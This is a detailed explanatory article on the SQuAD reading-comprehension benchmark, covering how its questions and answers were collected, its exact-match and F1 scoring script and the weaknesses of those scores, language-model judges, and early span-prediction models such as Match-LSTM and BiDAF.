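# SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0: span prediction, unanswerable questions and scoring in a reading-comprehension benchmark

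## What a SQuAD question asks and how the questions were collected

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a collection of more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Researchers use it to train and test programs on reading comprehension. A program receives a paragraph and a question, and must mark the words in the paragraph that answer the question. Pranav Rajpurkar, Jian Zhang, Konstantin Lopyrev and Percy Liang of Stanford University released the dataset in June 2016, and it soon became one of the most widely used tests of its kind. In version 1.1, every question is supposed to have an answer in its paragraph. Version 2.0, from 2018, adds over 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer, and a program should return nothing for these.

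### A passage and its questions

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the task with a short passage about precipitation and three questions. The passage first defines precipitation as any product of condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". It then lists the main forms and describes how droplets merge with raindrops or ice crystals inside a cloud. The answer to the first question, "What causes precipitation to fall?", is "gravity". The second asks for a main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail, and the answer is "graupel" (soft pellets of ice). The third asks where droplets collide with ice crystals, and the answer is "within a cloud".

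None of this is hard for a person, but even the gravity question takes some work for a program. The passage never uses the word "cause", so the program has to find the phrase about falling under gravity and interpret "under" as indicating a cause rather than a place.

Every answer in SQuAD is a *span*, a continuous stretch of text in the passage that can be one word or a whole clause. Each record in the data files holds an identifier, the title of the Wikipedia article, the passage (labeled "context"), the question, and the answer. The answer consists of its text and the position of its first character in the passage, counting from zero. The answer "gravity" starts at position 109, so its seven letters occupy characters 109 to 115.

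The position matters because the same words can occur twice in a passage. A tutorial from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, shows a question about when Pope Paul VI formally named Mary mother of the Church, with the answer "1964". That year appears early in the passage, in the date he opened a session of the Council, and again near the end, in the date of the pronouncement. The record gives position 595, which is the second occurrence. Positions become wrong if the text shifts. The copy of SQuAD in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, needed corrections to 19 records after white space was removed from passages. The Wolfram Data Repository's *SQuAD v1.1* adds one to every position because Wolfram's programming language counts from one.

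### Tokens, scores and data splits

Most systems that compete on SQuAD are neural networks that process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. In the Hugging Face tutorial, the word "name" stays whole, while the rarer "Sylvain" becomes three tokens. The software also records which characters each token covers, so that it can convert the answer's character position into a token position for training and convert the tokens the network predicts back into text.

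The *encoder* is the part of the network that converts each token into a list of numbers reflecting both the token and its surroundings. "Under" in "falls under gravity" thus gets different numbers from "under" in "under the bridge". From these lists the network computes a raw score for each option it has to choose between. Such a score is a *logit*. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and the *softmax* function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

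pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over all options. With three options and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Since about 2018, most encoders have been trained in two stages. A model such as Google's BERT first learns general patterns of language from a large amount of ordinary text. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on a specific task. For SQuAD, the model is given passages with questions, and its internal numbers are adjusted to make the right answers more probable.

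The questions a model learns from form the *training set*. Developers check and tune their systems on a separate *development set*, whose questions and answers are also public. The organisers keep the *hidden test set* to themselves. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) explain in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* that a team uploads its program to CodaLab, an online platform for running experiments, and gets it working on the development questions. The organisers then rerun it on the test questions. The team sees only its score, so it cannot tune its system to individual test questions.

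### Why Stanford built it

By 2016, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had driven much of the progress in image recognition. The Stanford group wanted a comparable dataset for reading comprehension. Few existing reading-comprehension datasets were both large and of high quality.

MCTest was a high-quality dataset from 2013. Crowdworkers wrote 660 short stories for it, each with four multiple-choice questions. Answering them required common sense and often meant combining information from more than one sentence. But 2,640 questions are too few to train a network with millions of parameters. An earlier collection of real school exercises for third to sixth grade had only 600 questions.

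The large datasets came from automatic procedures. One procedure took CNN and Daily Mail news articles and their summaries, and blanked out a name in the summary, which the system had to restore from the article. This produced 1.4 million questions. The Children's Book Test similarly removed single words from stories, producing 688,000 questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues call such datasets semi-synthetic. They object that a passage merely suggests the missing word, whereas the answer to a proper comprehension question follows from the text. They also cite an analysis from earlier in 2016 that found the CNN and Daily Mail questions needed less reasoning than people had assumed, and that systems were already close to the best possible score.

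The first release of SQuAD had 107,785 question-answer pairs, about 41 times as many as MCTest. The paper's figure of almost two orders of magnitude is a little high. SQuAD also replaced multiple choice with answers that are spans of the passage. A passage of L words contains L(L + 1)/2 possible spans. SQuAD passages average about 120 words, according to *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025), so a typical one has about 7,260 candidate answers, compared with four per question in MCTest. Most of these candidates are nonsense, and a system can rule them out quickly.

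Spans are practical, too. A computer can grade them by comparing words, which is much harder with free-form answers. They were also useful for search. Rajpurkar (2017), in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, points out that search engines could often find the right document but left the user to look through snippets for the answer. A system that picked out the shortest stretch of text answering the question would do that last step for the user.

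### Collecting passages, questions and answers

The group drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure that ranks a page by how many pages link to it and how highly those pages rank. It removed images, figures and tables and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs.

Some passages in the published data are shorter than 500 characters. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), who rebuilt the collection process with the original code for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, learned from Rajpurkar that the 500-character minimum was introduced midway through collection. One of the training passages in the Hugging Face tutorial, about the first roads between Atlantic City and the mainland, is about 200 characters long.

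Crowdworkers then wrote the questions on Daemo, a crowdsourcing platform that recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers had to live in the United States or Canada, have completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks, and have a 97% acceptance rate. They earned $9 an hour. Each task covered a whole article, with a suggested four minutes per paragraph. At that pace, the 43-paragraph article on oxygen would take almost three hours and earn a worker about $26.

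For each paragraph, the worker typed up to five questions and highlighted the smallest segment of the text that answered each one. The paragraph stayed on the screen throughout. To discourage workers from simply turning its sentences into questions, the designers placed a reminder above every paragraph to ask hard questions and avoid the paragraph's own words and phrases, and they disabled copying and pasting from the text.

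The instructions to workers, which Miller and colleagues reproduce, also included examples of good and bad questions about a paragraph on the singer Beyoncé. A good question asked which artist was Beyoncé's major influence. One bad question was "How old was she at his first concert?", because a reader cannot tell who "she" and "his" refer to. Another was bad because it had two parts, asking both where and when Beyoncé presented an award. The other bad examples included a question whose answer was a list of nine singers and a fill-in-the-blank style question. These instructions are part of the reason the dataset leans towards short, single facts.

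The workers did not always follow their instructions. The Hugging Face tutorial shows ten randomly chosen training questions. One asks what two things the mentors on a television show helped with, and another is "What is the aim of this?"

Each training question has only the answer that its writer highlighted. For each question in the development and test sets, the group collected at least two more answers from other workers, who saw the passage and the questions but not the first answer. These workers were asked to select the shortest span that answered each question, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes, and could leave a question blank if no span answered it. The extra *reference answers* make the scoring fairer, since two careful readers may mark slightly different spans, and they gave the group a first estimate of human performance. They also show some noise in the data,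 since at least one of the additional workers found no answer in the passage for 2.6% of the questions.

### What version 1.1 contains

The group split the data by article, so all the questions about one article fall in the same set. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives the following counts for version 1.1.

| Set | Articles | Questions | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 442 | 87,599 | yes |
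| Development | 48 | 10,570 | yes |
| Test | 46 | 9,533 | no |
| Total | 536 | 107,702 | |

The total is 83 fewer than the 107,785 pairs in version 1.0. Between the two versions, the makers cleaned up white space in answers and removed malformed answers, which probably explains the difference.

Because SQuAD is split by article, the test articles don't appear in the training set, but they are the same kind of text. The split also means that the development set's 10,570 questions cover only 48 subjects, an average of about 220 questions each. Stanford University's *Explore SQuAD* lists these subjects, which range from Super Bowl 50 and *Doctor Who* to chloroplasts, the Black Death and computational complexity theory.

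Rajpurkar and colleagues automatically sorted the answers in the development set by type. Dates and other numbers make up 19.8%, names of people, places and other entities 32.6%, and common noun phrases such as "property damage" 31.8%. The remaining 15.8% are adjective phrases, verb phrases, clauses and other answers. Answers in the older fill-in-the-blank datasets were always a single word or name.

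To find out what a reader has to do to get from question to answer, Rajpurkar and colleagues also labelled 192 questions by hand, four from each of the 48 development articles. A question could receive more than one label.

- In 64.1% the sentence structure of the question differed from that of the sentence with the answer. "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" goes with a long list of current faculty in which one name has that description attached.
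- In 33.3% the reader had to match synonyms, such as "called" and "referred to as".
- In 9.1% the match needed outside knowledge, for instance that the European Parliament is a governing body.
- In 13.6% the reader had to combine sentences, often only to work out what "they" referred to.
- 6.1% were ambiguous, or had an answer with which the labellers disagreed. One asks for *the* main goal of criminal punishment where the passage speaks of *a* major goal.

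Miller and colleagues repeated the labelling with their own sample of 192 development questions. They found that 62.5% had a different sentence structure, close to the original figure, but only 8.9% needed several sentences and 1.6% were ambiguous. With samples this small, the gap in the multi-sentence figure could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap in ambiguity, and the second group of labellers was probably more lenient. In both samples, roughly nine questions in ten can be answered from a single sentence.

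The Stanford group also measured differences in sentence structure automatically, using dependency trees, which are diagrams of the grammatical links between the words in a sentence. The method looks for a word that occurs in both the question and the answer sentence. In the question, it traces the path through the tree from that word to the question word ("who", "what"), and in the answer sentence it traces the path from the same word to the answer. It then counts the insertions and deletions needed to turn one path into the other, and keeps the lowest count over all the shared words. "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" scores 0 against a sentence in which students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak, because "who" and "students" occupy the same grammatical position. The change from "went" to "thronged" does not affect the score because the measure ignores vocabulary.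 A question about the effect of the high school movement on the supply of skilled workers scores 6.

Rajpurkar wrote in 2017 that telling workers to use their own words produced a harder dataset, in which simple string matching would often fail. Later measurements are more mixed. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* reports that 53% of question words also occur in the passage, as do 49% of content words and about 21% of pairs of adjacent words. Some overlap is inevitable, since a question about the Rankine cycle has to mention the Rankine cycle. But according to *Learning to Ask* (2017), most questions have an overlap of more than 50% with the sentence that contains the answer. About 6.67% share no meaningful word with that sentence, mostly because of errors in the recorded answer positions.

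### The 2016 baselines

To find out how difficult the task was, Rajpurkar and colleagues tested a few simple systems on version 1.0. They scored the systems by exact match, which gives credit only for a complete match with a reference answer, and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. The systems chose their answers from spans that a parser had identified as complete grammatical units, such as noun phrases. Only 77.3% of the correct answers in the development set were such units, so no system could get an exact match on the rest.

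Choosing a candidate at random gave an F1 of 4.3 on the test set. The word-overlap baseline kept the candidates whose sentences shared the most words and word pairs with the question, then chose among them with a matching rule from the MCTest paper. Its F1 was about 20. Word overlap may help find the right sentence, but it helps little in choosing among the phrases inside it.

The third system was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that learns a weight for each feature of a candidate and adds the weights up. Some of its 180 million features counted matching words, and others recorded the candidate's length or grammatical type. The two most useful groups of features paired words of the question with words in or near the candidate (such as "cause" with "under") and described the grammatical path between a shared word and the candidate. The system reached an F1 of 51.0 and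 an exact match of 40.4%, compared with an F1 of 86.8 for crowdworkers. Without those two groups, its F1 on the development set fell to 35.8. It had also memorised much of its training data, scoring an F1 of 91.7 on the questions it was trained on.

Its results depended heavily on the type of answer.

| Answer type | Example | Share of answers | F1 of the logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common noun phrase | property damage | 31.8% | 46.5 |
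| Other named entity | ABC Sports | 15.3% | 52.2 |
| Person | Thomas Coke | 12.9% | 56.2 |
| Number other than a date | 12 | 10.9% | 62.5 |
| Date | 19 October 1512 | 8.9% | 72.1 |
| Verb phrase | returned to Earth | 5.5% | 31.2 |
| Location | Germany | 4.4% | 55.4 |
| Adjective phrase | second-largest | 3.9% | 37.9 |
| Clause | to avoid trivialization | 3.7% | 34.3 |
| Other | quietly | 2.7% | 34.8 |

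A passage usually contains only a few dates, so a system that recognises a "when" question has few candidate answers to choose from. Answers that are verb phrases or clauses can't be narrowed down this way. The system also did worse the more the question's structure differed from that of the answer sentence, while human scores hardly changed.

The logistic regression picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, and Rajpurkar and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty lay in finding the exact span within it. The F1 score supports this, but less strongly than the 79.3% might suggest. The system lost 49 of 100 possible F1 points. Wrong sentences can account for at most 20.7 of those, so at least 28 were lost to wrong spans in the right sentence. Some of those 28 points were lost because the parser had left many correct answers off the list of candidates, so the figure overstates how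 hard it was to choose among them.

### What the format leaves out

A good score on version 1.1 shows that a system can find the words in a short text that answer a question about it. This is easier than ordinary question answering, mainly because the text always contains the answer. As Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged in 2018, a system therefore only has to select the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports the answer.

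The answer is also always one continuous span of the passage. SQuAD therefore cannot include yes-or-no questions, or questions whose answer is split between two sentences unless a single span covers both parts. If a passage names three treaties without giving their number, SQuAD cannot include a question about how many there were.

Finally, SQuAD's question writers already knew the answer. Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) argue in *TyDi QA*, a question-answering dataset in 11 languages, that this changes the questions, because people who have just read a sentence tend to reuse its words and grammar. For their own dataset, they showed writers only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for questions the writers wanted answered. These questions were vaguer ("What is sugar made from?" could be answered with a plant or a chemical formula), and depending on the language, between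 46% and 82% had no answer in the article that a search returned. They add that by 2020 systems had mostly solved the datasets whose writers saw the answer, including SQuAD, but had made much less progress on Natural Questions and QuAC, whose writers did not. That comparison is suggestive at best, because either dataset could be harder for other reasons. Natural Questions also makes systems search whole articles, and QuAC consists of dialogues.

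SQuAD's question writers had the passage in front of them, so they could also leave context out of their questions. *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR* (2021), which introduces a German counterpart, reports training annotators to tell complete SQuAD questions from incomplete ones. "When did Israel join the OECD?" makes sense on its own, but "What year did Albert die?" makes sense only to a reader who knows which Albert the paragraph is about.

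## How a predicted answer is scored

A system's output on SQuAD is a file that pairs each question's identifier with a piece of text. For each version, 1.1 and 2.0, the dataset's makers published a short Python script that compares this text with the reference answers and computes two scores, exact match (EM) and F1. Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* is a copy of the first script, and Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* is a copy of the second. The two scripts score ordinary answers the same way but differ in a few rare cases and in how they handle unanswerable questions, which a later section covers.

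Both scripts compare only the text of answers. The character positions in the data files help to train a system but are not used in scoring, so a program that selects the wrong occurrence of "1964" in the passage about Pope Paul VI still gets full marks.

### Normalisation

Before comparing anything, the script puts the prediction and the reference answer through the same four steps:

1. It converts all letters to lower case.
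2. It deletes punctuation marks.
3. It replaces the whole words "a", "an" and "the" with a space.
4. It reduces every run of white space to a single space and trims the ends.

Lowercasing turns "The U.S. Army" into "the u.s. army", removing punctuation gives "the us army", and removing the article and extra whitespace leaves "us army". A prediction of "US Army" becomes the same string, so it counts as the same answer.

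The second step deletes punctuation without leaving a space, so "well-known" becomes the single word "wellknown", while "well known" remains two words. It removes only the 32 punctuation marks in ASCII, the basic English character set, which include the hyphen but not the longer dash that Wikipedia uses in ranges. "1910-1940" with a hyphen becomes "19101940", but "1910–1940" with a dash stays the same, so the two don't match.

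Such mismatches seldom affect a system that marks spans, because its answer and the reference answer are both copied character for character from the passage. They matter much more for a system that generates the text of its answer.

### Exact match and F1

EM for one question is 1 if the two normalised strings are identical and 0 if they differ in any way.

For F1, the script splits each normalised string at the spaces. The resulting tokens are whole words, unlike the word pieces inside a model. The script then counts the tokens that the two answers have in common. A word that occurs twice in one answer and once in the other counts once. From this count it computes *precision*, the share of the prediction's tokens that also occur in the reference, and *recall*, the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the prediction:

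precision = shared tokens / tokens in the prediction

recall = shared tokens / tokens in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the answers share no token, F1 is 0.

Rajpurkar and colleagues give "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" as an example of two crowdworker answers that did not match. Suppose the first is a system's prediction and the second is the reference. Normalisation removes "the", which leaves two tokens in the prediction and four in the reference. Both of the prediction's tokens occur in the reference, so precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.667, and EM is 0.

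F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. This prevents a system from scoring well by returning a whole passage to be sure of including the answer. If the passage had 120 words and the answer had two, recall would be 1, but precision would be 2/120 and F1 about 0.03. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be about 0.51.

Word order has no effect on F1. "Germany defeated France" and "France defeated Germany" have an F1 of 1 and an EM of 0.

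### The maximum and the average

Most questions in the development and test sets have several reference answers. The script scores the prediction against each of them and keeps the highest EM and the highest F1. If a second worker had marked "the monsoon trough", the prediction "monsoon trough" would match that answer exactly after normalisation, so its EM would rise from 0 to 1 and its F1 from 0.667 to 1.

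The final EM and F1 scores are averages over all questions, multiplied by 100. If a system gets one of three answers exactly right, one with the F1 of 0.667 above, and one entirely wrong, its EM is 33.3 and its F1 is 55.6. Every question has the same weight, however long its answer. Version 1.1 has 10,570 development questions, so a difference of 0.1 points in EM on that set corresponds to about 11 questions.

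The version 1.1 script gives a question without a prediction a score of 0. The version 2.0 script prints a warning, leaves the question out, and then stops with an error when it computes separate totals for answerable and unanswerable questions.

### Why more reference answers raise the scores

Because the script keeps the maximum score, an extra reference answer can raise a prediction's score but not lower it, except in a rare case in the version 2.0 script, described below. How much scores rise depends on how often careful readers mark different spans. According to Rajpurkar and colleagues, most mismatches between the workers came from one including extra phrases that another left out, as with the monsoon trough, and seldom from real disagreement about the answer.

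*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) reports how extra reference answers affect the F1 of three systems. BiDAF is a neural network from 2016, and XLNet and LUKE are later systems that start from a pretrained language model. When the same answers were scored against all the references (about three per question on average) instead of only one, each system's F1 on the development set rose by about 7.5 points, from 73.3 to 80.8 for BiDAF, from 86.6 to 94.2 for XLNet and from 87.3 to 95.0 for LUKE.

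F1 scores are therefore comparable only if they use similar numbers of reference answers per question. A developer who sets aside some training questions for a private test will get lower scores than on the development set, because training questions have just one reference each. The number of references also affects the human baseline, as a later section explains. Taking the maximum also means that a wrong prediction counts as right if it matches one careless worker's answer.

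### Where the rules misjudge an answer

The rules work well for names and dates that everyone writes the same way. The table shows some pairs where they fail. The examples about Napoleon, sea levels, teachers, rain and complexity theory are SQuAD questions collected by Bulian and colleagues, and the others follow directly from the script. The EM and F1 values are for a single reference answer.

| Reference answer | Prediction | EM | F1 | Sensible verdict |
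|---|---|---|---|---|
| well-known | well known | 0 | 0 | right |
| twenty | 20 | 0 | 0 | right |
| Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | 0 | right |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | 0 | right |
| secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0 | 0.80 | right |
| infrequent rain | rain | 0 | 0.67 | wrong |
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0 | 0.83 | wrong |
| 3.5 million | 35 million | 1 | 1 | wrong |

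In the row about teachers, "secondary school" is a complete answer because the question asked what types of teachers were retiring the most. It would be a poor answer to a question about who was retiring, but neither score takes the question into account.

The two wrong answers with a high F1 are more troubling. One question asks what, apart from sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California, and the predicted answer, "rain", is the opposite of the truth. The prediction about P and NP (two classes of computational problems) shares five of its six words with the reference but states a different proposition.

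In the last row, deleting punctuation turns "3.5" into "35", so the two answers match. A span system would rarely make this error, since the passage would have to contain both numbers, but a system that writes its own answers could omit the decimal point and still get full marks.

A different problem arises when the reference answer is a single article, such as "A" for a blood group, because normalisation reduces it to an empty string. In the version 1.1 script, the correct prediction "A" has an EM of 1, because the two empty strings are identical, and an F1 of 0, because they share no tokens. This is the only case where EM is higher than F1. The version 2.0 script drops any reference that normalises to an empty string and, if no others are left, uses an empty string as the reference. "A" still gets full marks, but so do "the" and an empty prediction. An extra reference can also lower the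 version 2.0 score. If a second worker had marked "group A", which normalises to "group", the correct prediction "A" would score 0 on both measures.

Cases like the blood group are too rare to change an average score much. Disagreements over how much of a phrase to include are common, and they are the main reason researchers have compared the two scores with human judgement.

### Comparisons with human judgement

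Bulian and colleagues did this on the largest scale, collecting 23,260 human ratings of predictions on SQuAD that did not exactly match the reference. Some predictions came from BiDAF, XLNet and LUKE on the development set. The rest came from five copies of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Each copy trained on four fifths of the training set and answered the questions in the remaining fifth.

The raters read the question, the passage, the reference answer and the prediction. They first decided whether the prediction was a completely different answer. If it was not, they decided whether it would tell someone who asked the question at least as much as the reference, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. Under this definition of equivalence, a prediction can add useful detail to the reference but can't omit useful detail from it. F1 can't capture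 this distinction because swapping the prediction and the reference doesn't change the score.

The raters accepted 55% of the pairs. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time, which suggests that the task was reasonably clear. Acceptable answers were common at every level of F1 above zero, so an answer with an F1 of 0.6 is not necessarily twice as good as one with 0.3.

To test how well F1 predicts the raters' verdict, the group counted any F1 above 0.5 as "equivalent". This rule agreed with the raters on 76% of the test pairs, and on 83% with the cut-off that worked best on the training data. EM agreed on 55%, but that figure has little meaning because the group had already removed all exact matches. EM therefore rejected every remaining pair, and the 55% is the share that the raters also rejected.

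The group also trained a BERT model, called BERT matching or BEM, on about 9,000 of the rated pairs to predict the verdict from the question and the two answers. It agreed with the raters on 90% of the test pairs. Adding the passage to the input made it slightly worse, and the group estimates that only 2% to 3% of the pairs need a closer look at the passage.

The picture changes when whole systems are compared instead of single answers. These are the results for the full development set of version 1.1:

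| System | EM | F1 | BEM | Accepted by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| LUKE | 89.8 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

EM greatly understates the accuracy of every system. The raters accepted about 41% of BiDAF's answers that matched no reference answer, and roughly 70% of those from XLNet and LUKE. As systems improve, a larger share of the answers that EM counts as wrong are correct answers that no annotator had marked.

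F1 is unreliable for single answers, but it comes within about 2.5 points of the human figure for all three because its errors partly cancel out. It gives too little credit to many good answers and some credit to bad ones. F1 is the better of the two official scores for estimating roughly how often a system is right.

Neither EM nor F1 is good enough to separate the two strongest systems. At the time of the study, LUKE was first on the version 1.1 leaderboard and XLNet second. LUKE leads by 1.2 points in EM and 0.8 in F1, but by only 0.1 according to the raters, which is within the margin of error. BEM, the trained model, does no better, since it puts LUKE a full point ahead.

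In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021), Risch, Möller and colleagues took 942 pairs of SQuAD reference answers in which two workers had marked different text for the same question. Team members labelled each pair as dissimilar, approximately similar or equivalent. The group then measured how closely several automatic scores followed these labels, using a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

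In 376 pairs, the two answers shared at least one word. For these pairs, F1 had a correlation of 0.60 with the human labels, compared with 0.75 for the group's own measure, SAS, a neural network that processes both answers together and estimates how similar their meanings are. In the other 566 pairs, the answers had no words in common. F1 is always 0 for such pairs, regardless of what the answers mean, while SAS had a correlation of 0.56 with the human labels, close to the 0.61 between the first two human labellers.

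This shows that meaning-based scores can detect some similarity between answers that share no words. It does not show how often F1 fails in practice, because the pairs were chosen for having little or no overlap. SAS also does not use the question as input, so it cannot account for "secondary school" being enough when the question already mentions teachers.

### Language models as judges

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models to grade predicted answers. The model is given the question, the reference answer and the prediction, and judges whether the prediction is correct. It can treat "20" and "twenty" as the same number without special training.

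In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on four datasets that use the same two scores as SQuAD. Eight language models answered 161 questions, and team members marked all 1,288 answers by hand. The correlation with the human marks was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. The gap is so large partly because the models tended to answer in full sentences. "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" is correct when the reference is "2", but it scores zero on both EM and F1 because the two share no word. Span systems don't answer like this, so the low correlations for EM and F1 do not apply to them.

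The judge was weakest on occupations, with a correlation of 0.35. One question asked which profession two men shared, and the reference answer was "actor". The prediction listed actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer. The human marker rejected it, but Qwen accepted it.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 36 language models and compared several ways of grading them, including on SQuAD 2.0. They used a larger language model's verdicts as the standard, after human annotators had agreed with 97.5% of a sample of those verdicts across all their tasks. Their string-matching rule used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, rather than SQuAD's F1. It agreed with the standard on 72.3% of the SQuAD 2.0 answers. Two general-purpose judges with 12 and 14 billion parameters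 reached 81.1%, and a BERT-style model with 210 million parameters that they trained for grading reached 89.3%.

The small model had an advantage over the general-purpose judges in that last comparison, because it learned from verdicts by the same large model that set the standard and its training data included SQuAD questions. Still, a judge's agreement with the standard clearly does not depend on size alone, and an untrained judge can do worse than string matching. One with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the standard on just 62.7% of the SQuAD answers.

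In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) gave 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions to two commercial models. For answerable questions, they sent the answers that failed exact match (EM) to a separate judge. One passage mentions the problem of finding a round trip through all sites in Milan that is at most 10 km long. Sekharan and colleagues point out that "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" would be correct but have an EM of 0. Its F1 under the official formula is 0.57 against the closest of the three references.

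Claude Opus 4.6 had an EM of 85.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 86.7. When the judge gave credit for answers close in meaning to a reference, Claude scored 92.8 and Gemini 91.7. This reversal is not enough to conclude that Claude is the better reader, because the judge scored answers from 0 to 1 and its instructions allowed partial credit even for answers on the right topic with major differences in meaning. The judge scored only answers that had failed EM, so it could raise a model's score but not lower it.

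### The case for string matching

The simplest argument for the official script is that it is fast and free. In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) timed the grading of 10,000 answers. EM and F1 each took about three seconds on an ordinary processor and cost nothing, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. Prices have changed since, but a developer who checks a system after every round of training may need to grade hundreds of thousands of answers.

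The script also returns the same score for the same file today as it did in 2016, and anyone can check the result by hand. A commercial judge may change when its provider updates the model. Teams that use different judges, or give the same judge different instructions, can't compare their scores directly.

Judges also make mistakes that string matching can't make. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four question sets with wrong ones, such as the name of another person. A judge that follows its instructions should accept predictions that match the new reference. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, because the model often relied on facts learned in training instead of the reference. This matters for SQuAD because the right answer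 is whatever a Wikipedia passage from 2016 or earlier states, even if the facts have changed. Newer models may have largely overcome the problem, since GPT-5 lost less than three points in every test.

Language-model judges can also reject correct answers that differ from the reference. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from different cultures, the judges agreed with human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. But each judge rejected 25% to 29% of the valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of the plainly correct answers. Riddles have alternative solutions much more often than SQuAD questions do, so the figure for SQuAD is probably lower.

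*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how language models hold to their answers in conversation, tried a judge but went back to string matching when the judge failed to meet a standard set in advance. Its matching rule accepts a prediction if it equals the reference or if either contains the other. The paper acknowledges that this rule would wrongly accept "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the right answer is Edward Hopper.

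String matching is also better at ranking systems than at grading single answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, string-overlap scores for whole systems had correlations above 0.85 with human judgement on text questions. The best language-model judge had correlations above 0.95 in most cases. A free string-matching script is usually enough to identify the best of several quite different systems, but it is less reliable when the systems are close, as the comparison of LUKE and XLNet shows.

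The two approaches can also be combined. Ho and colleagues found that sending only the non-matching answers to the judge gave almost the same scores as sending all of them. A team can therefore publish the official EM and F1, which remain comparable with older results, and run the judge only on the answers that don't match. For LUKE on the version 1.1 development set, that would be about 1,080 of the 10,570 answers.

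## How a model picks a span: the start and end scores

Most neural systems built for SQuAD give every token in the passage one score for being the first token of the answer and another for being the last, then return the span with the best total.

### Designs before BERT

The 2016 logistic regression model could choose only among phrases that a parser had found. When a training answer wasn't one of these phrases, Rajpurkar and colleagues used the shortest phrase that contained it as the target, so the model learned to return too much text on those questions.

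*Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (Wang and Jiang, 2016) does not use the parser. Its network uses LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier tokens. At each passage token, the network computes how well the token matches each word of the question and adds this information to the vector that represents the token. The last layer is a pointer network, which outputs positions in the input instead of words from a vocabulary.

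Wang and Jiang tried two versions of this last layer. The sequence model outputs the positions of the answer's tokens one after another until it outputs a stop signal. These positions don't have to be consecutive, so the result may not be a span. The boundary model outputs only a start and an end position, and the answer is every token from the start to the end.

The sequence model and the boundary model each have 882,000 parameters. On the development set, the sequence model reached an EM of 54.4 and an F1 of 68.2, and the boundary model reached an EM of 61.1 and an F1 of 71.2. A likely reason is that the boundary model makes only two decisions however long the answer is, while the sequence model has to get every token right and then stop at the right point.

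The boundary model at first chose a start before looking for an end. Searching all spans of up to 15 tokens for the best combination of start and end raised its EM to 63.0 and its F1 to 72.7. Long answers remained difficult, with EM only around 30% for answers of more than nine tokens, compared with about 67% for single-token answers. For a question about why the inventor Nikola Tesla went to Karlovac, the reference answer is "attend school at the Higher Real Gymnasium". The model's answer included the word "to" before "attend", so its EM against that reference is 0, while its F1 is 0.92.

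BiDAF, introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016), also predicts where the answer starts and ends. It matches the passage and the question in both directions, finding the question words that matter for each passage word and the passage words closest to any question word. A softmax over the passage then gives each word a probability of being the start. After one more LSTM layer, another softmax gives the probabilities for the end.

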